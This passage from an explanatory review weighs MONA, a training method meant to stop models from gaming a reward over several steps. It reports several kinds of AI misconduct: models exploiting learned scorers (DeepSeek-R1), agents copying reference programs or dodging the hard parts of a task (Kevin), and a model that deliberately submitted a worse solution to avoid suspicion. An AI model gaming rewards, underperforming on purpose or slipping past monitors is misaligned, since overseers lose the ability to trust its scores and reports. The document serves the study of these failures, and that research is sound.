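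In the pilot's best reported run, the agent never hacked, but it mostly failed at the task. It behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% in the original experiment.

The difference may have little to do with the evaluator, because the pilot trained for only 1,536 moves, compared with about a million in the original. An episode can take up to 50 moves, so the agent may have made only about 31 attempts. With so little practice, it might have failed even under perfect approval. The absence of hacking is also weak evidence, because an agent that rarely gets one box into the hole has little chance of getting two in. Heath acknowledges both problems and suggests another possible explanation, that the learned evaluator was too weak to teach the agent anything, good or bad.

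The pilot's evaluator was trained on examples that showed which attempts were hacks, an advantage that MONA is supposed to make unnecessary. Most settings had only one run, so 11.9% is a single good result rather than an average. A better comparison would train agents on perfect and learned approval for the same million moves, with several runs of each. Heath thinks longer training might either teach the agent the intended behaviour or bring hacking back.

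### Evidence from scoring reasoning steps

Researchers have studied in much more detail the related question of whether to score each step of a model's reasoning or only its final answer. Early results in mathematics, from Uesato and colleagues in 2022 and *Let's Verify Step by Step* in 2023, suggested that scoring steps need not reduce performance. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement in the second study at about 8%, and estimates that achieving it otherwise would have taken roughly eight times as much computing power in training. The additional training used about 0.001% as much computing power as the original training, but people had to check every reasoning step.

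DeepSeek tried scoring steps early in the development of its reasoning model R1 but gave it up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the company's reasons: in general reasoning, steps are hard to define, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, and using a model as the scorer inevitably leads to reward hacking, after which developers need to keep retraining the scorer. For R1-Zero, the first version, DeepSeek used fixed rules to reward correct answers and proper formatting. DeepSeek also had trouble with a learned scorer that rated whole replies for helpfulness. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the model learned to exploit that score, and how this could make it worse at complex reasoning.

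All of these problems would affect MONA too, because its evaluators also have to define and judge steps, and a model can game their judgements within a step. DeepSeek could check many answers by rule instead of judging steps, but MONA is most useful for work where no such rule exists. For that work, a developer who stopped judging the steps would still need someone to judge the final result, and the model could game that judgement too.

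In theory, models may not need step scores to learn efficiently. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, studied how much more data a system needs if it sees only the total score for each attempt. Their method infers the value of individual steps from the totals. For example, if trips with refundable fares score 0.2 higher on average than otherwise similar ones, a statistical fit can credit 0.2 to the fare, although nobody scored it separately. They prove that the extra data needed grows at most as a power of the number of steps, if the data cover the relevant situations well enough.

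That power can still matter on long tasks. In one of their main results, the limit on the error is proportional to

H^(3/2) / √N

where H is the number of steps and N is the number of attempts. If everything else stays the same, doubling the number of steps means that a developer may need eight times as many attempts for the same guarantee. This is an upper limit, so the actual requirement could be much lower.

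Most of this research doesn't test MONA, because the training still optimizes total reward across all steps. If an evaluator adds 0.5 to the score of every option at one step, a model trained with MONA makes the same choice at that step, since all the options gain equally, but a model trained with ordinary RL learns to reach that step whenever it can.

The research also leaves out the problem MONA addresses, which is a model hacking a flawed reward over several steps. Jia and colleagues assume the scores are correct, and the mathematics studies check answers the model cannot influence. These studies therefore can't measure what MONA would gain in exchange for lost capability. Uesato and colleagues' version with separate one-step episodes comes closest, but it too involved only word problems.

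Research on agents would be more informative, but nobody appears to have compared MONA with ordinary RL on long agent tasks while measuring both capability and hacking. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on shortened records, but that did not test MONA.

### Whether developers should use MONA, and whether they do

Farquhar and colleagues introduced the method in January 2025 but advised developers not to use it on current systems. They considered those systems too weak and their uses too low-stakes to justify the loss in capability. One member of the team said at the time that there wasn't much serious reward hacking. They recommended monitoring models more closely instead, and expected that developers could detect and fix most hacks before they caused a catastrophe.

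The claim about reward hacking now looks out of date. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests tool-using agents on six-step tasks and links reward hacking to training that relies heavily on reinforcement learning. Its most controlled comparison is between two DeepSeek models that share their original training but differ in all their later training, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause. Anthropic has reported that Claude Mythos deliberately submitted a worse solution to avoid suspicion, which is more worrying than exploiting a badly written scoring rule. Models can also now complete tasks that would take a person more than a day, which leaves more room for multi-step hacks.

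More reward hacking doesn't necessarily make MONA the right response. *Kevin* (2025) describes training models to write fast programs for graphics chips. Smaller models often copied the reference program they were supposed to replace. A stronger model rewrote the simple operations but left the ones most worth speeding up to the standard library. The developers responded by giving no reward to any program that called the library's functions. Both tricks work within a single answer, so MONA wouldn't have removed the incentive for them. Whether developers should now use MONA depends partly on how many current hacks require several steps, which nobody seems to have counted.

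Farquhar and colleagues described a case for using MONA earlier, when developers have a very important safety rule, can't tolerate even rare hidden violations, and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. Training a model against a weak monitor leaves the violations that the monitor can't detect, much as a weak antibiotic leaves resistant bacteria. For the same reason, they advise against ordinary RL over a whole task when a monitor supplies part of the reward, unless the developer can accept hidden reasoning. They think that if models become able to copy themselves, developers should assume that some important hacks will go undetected.

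No developer appears to have reported training a released model with MONA. This is fairly weak evidence that nobody uses it, because companies publish little about their training and may call the method something else. Lindner told Filan that some people once used "process supervision" to mean this method, but it now usually means any training that scores individual steps. He guessed the name MONA would last about two years. If RLHF on single replies counts as MONA, as Lindner thinks it does, the method is already common in chatbots, but no company has reported using it for agents that work on long tasks.

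Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid MONA. A model trained with it will normally earn less of the reward its developer measures, even if it does better work. To confirm that the work was no worse, the company would need a separate measure that the model couldn't influence.
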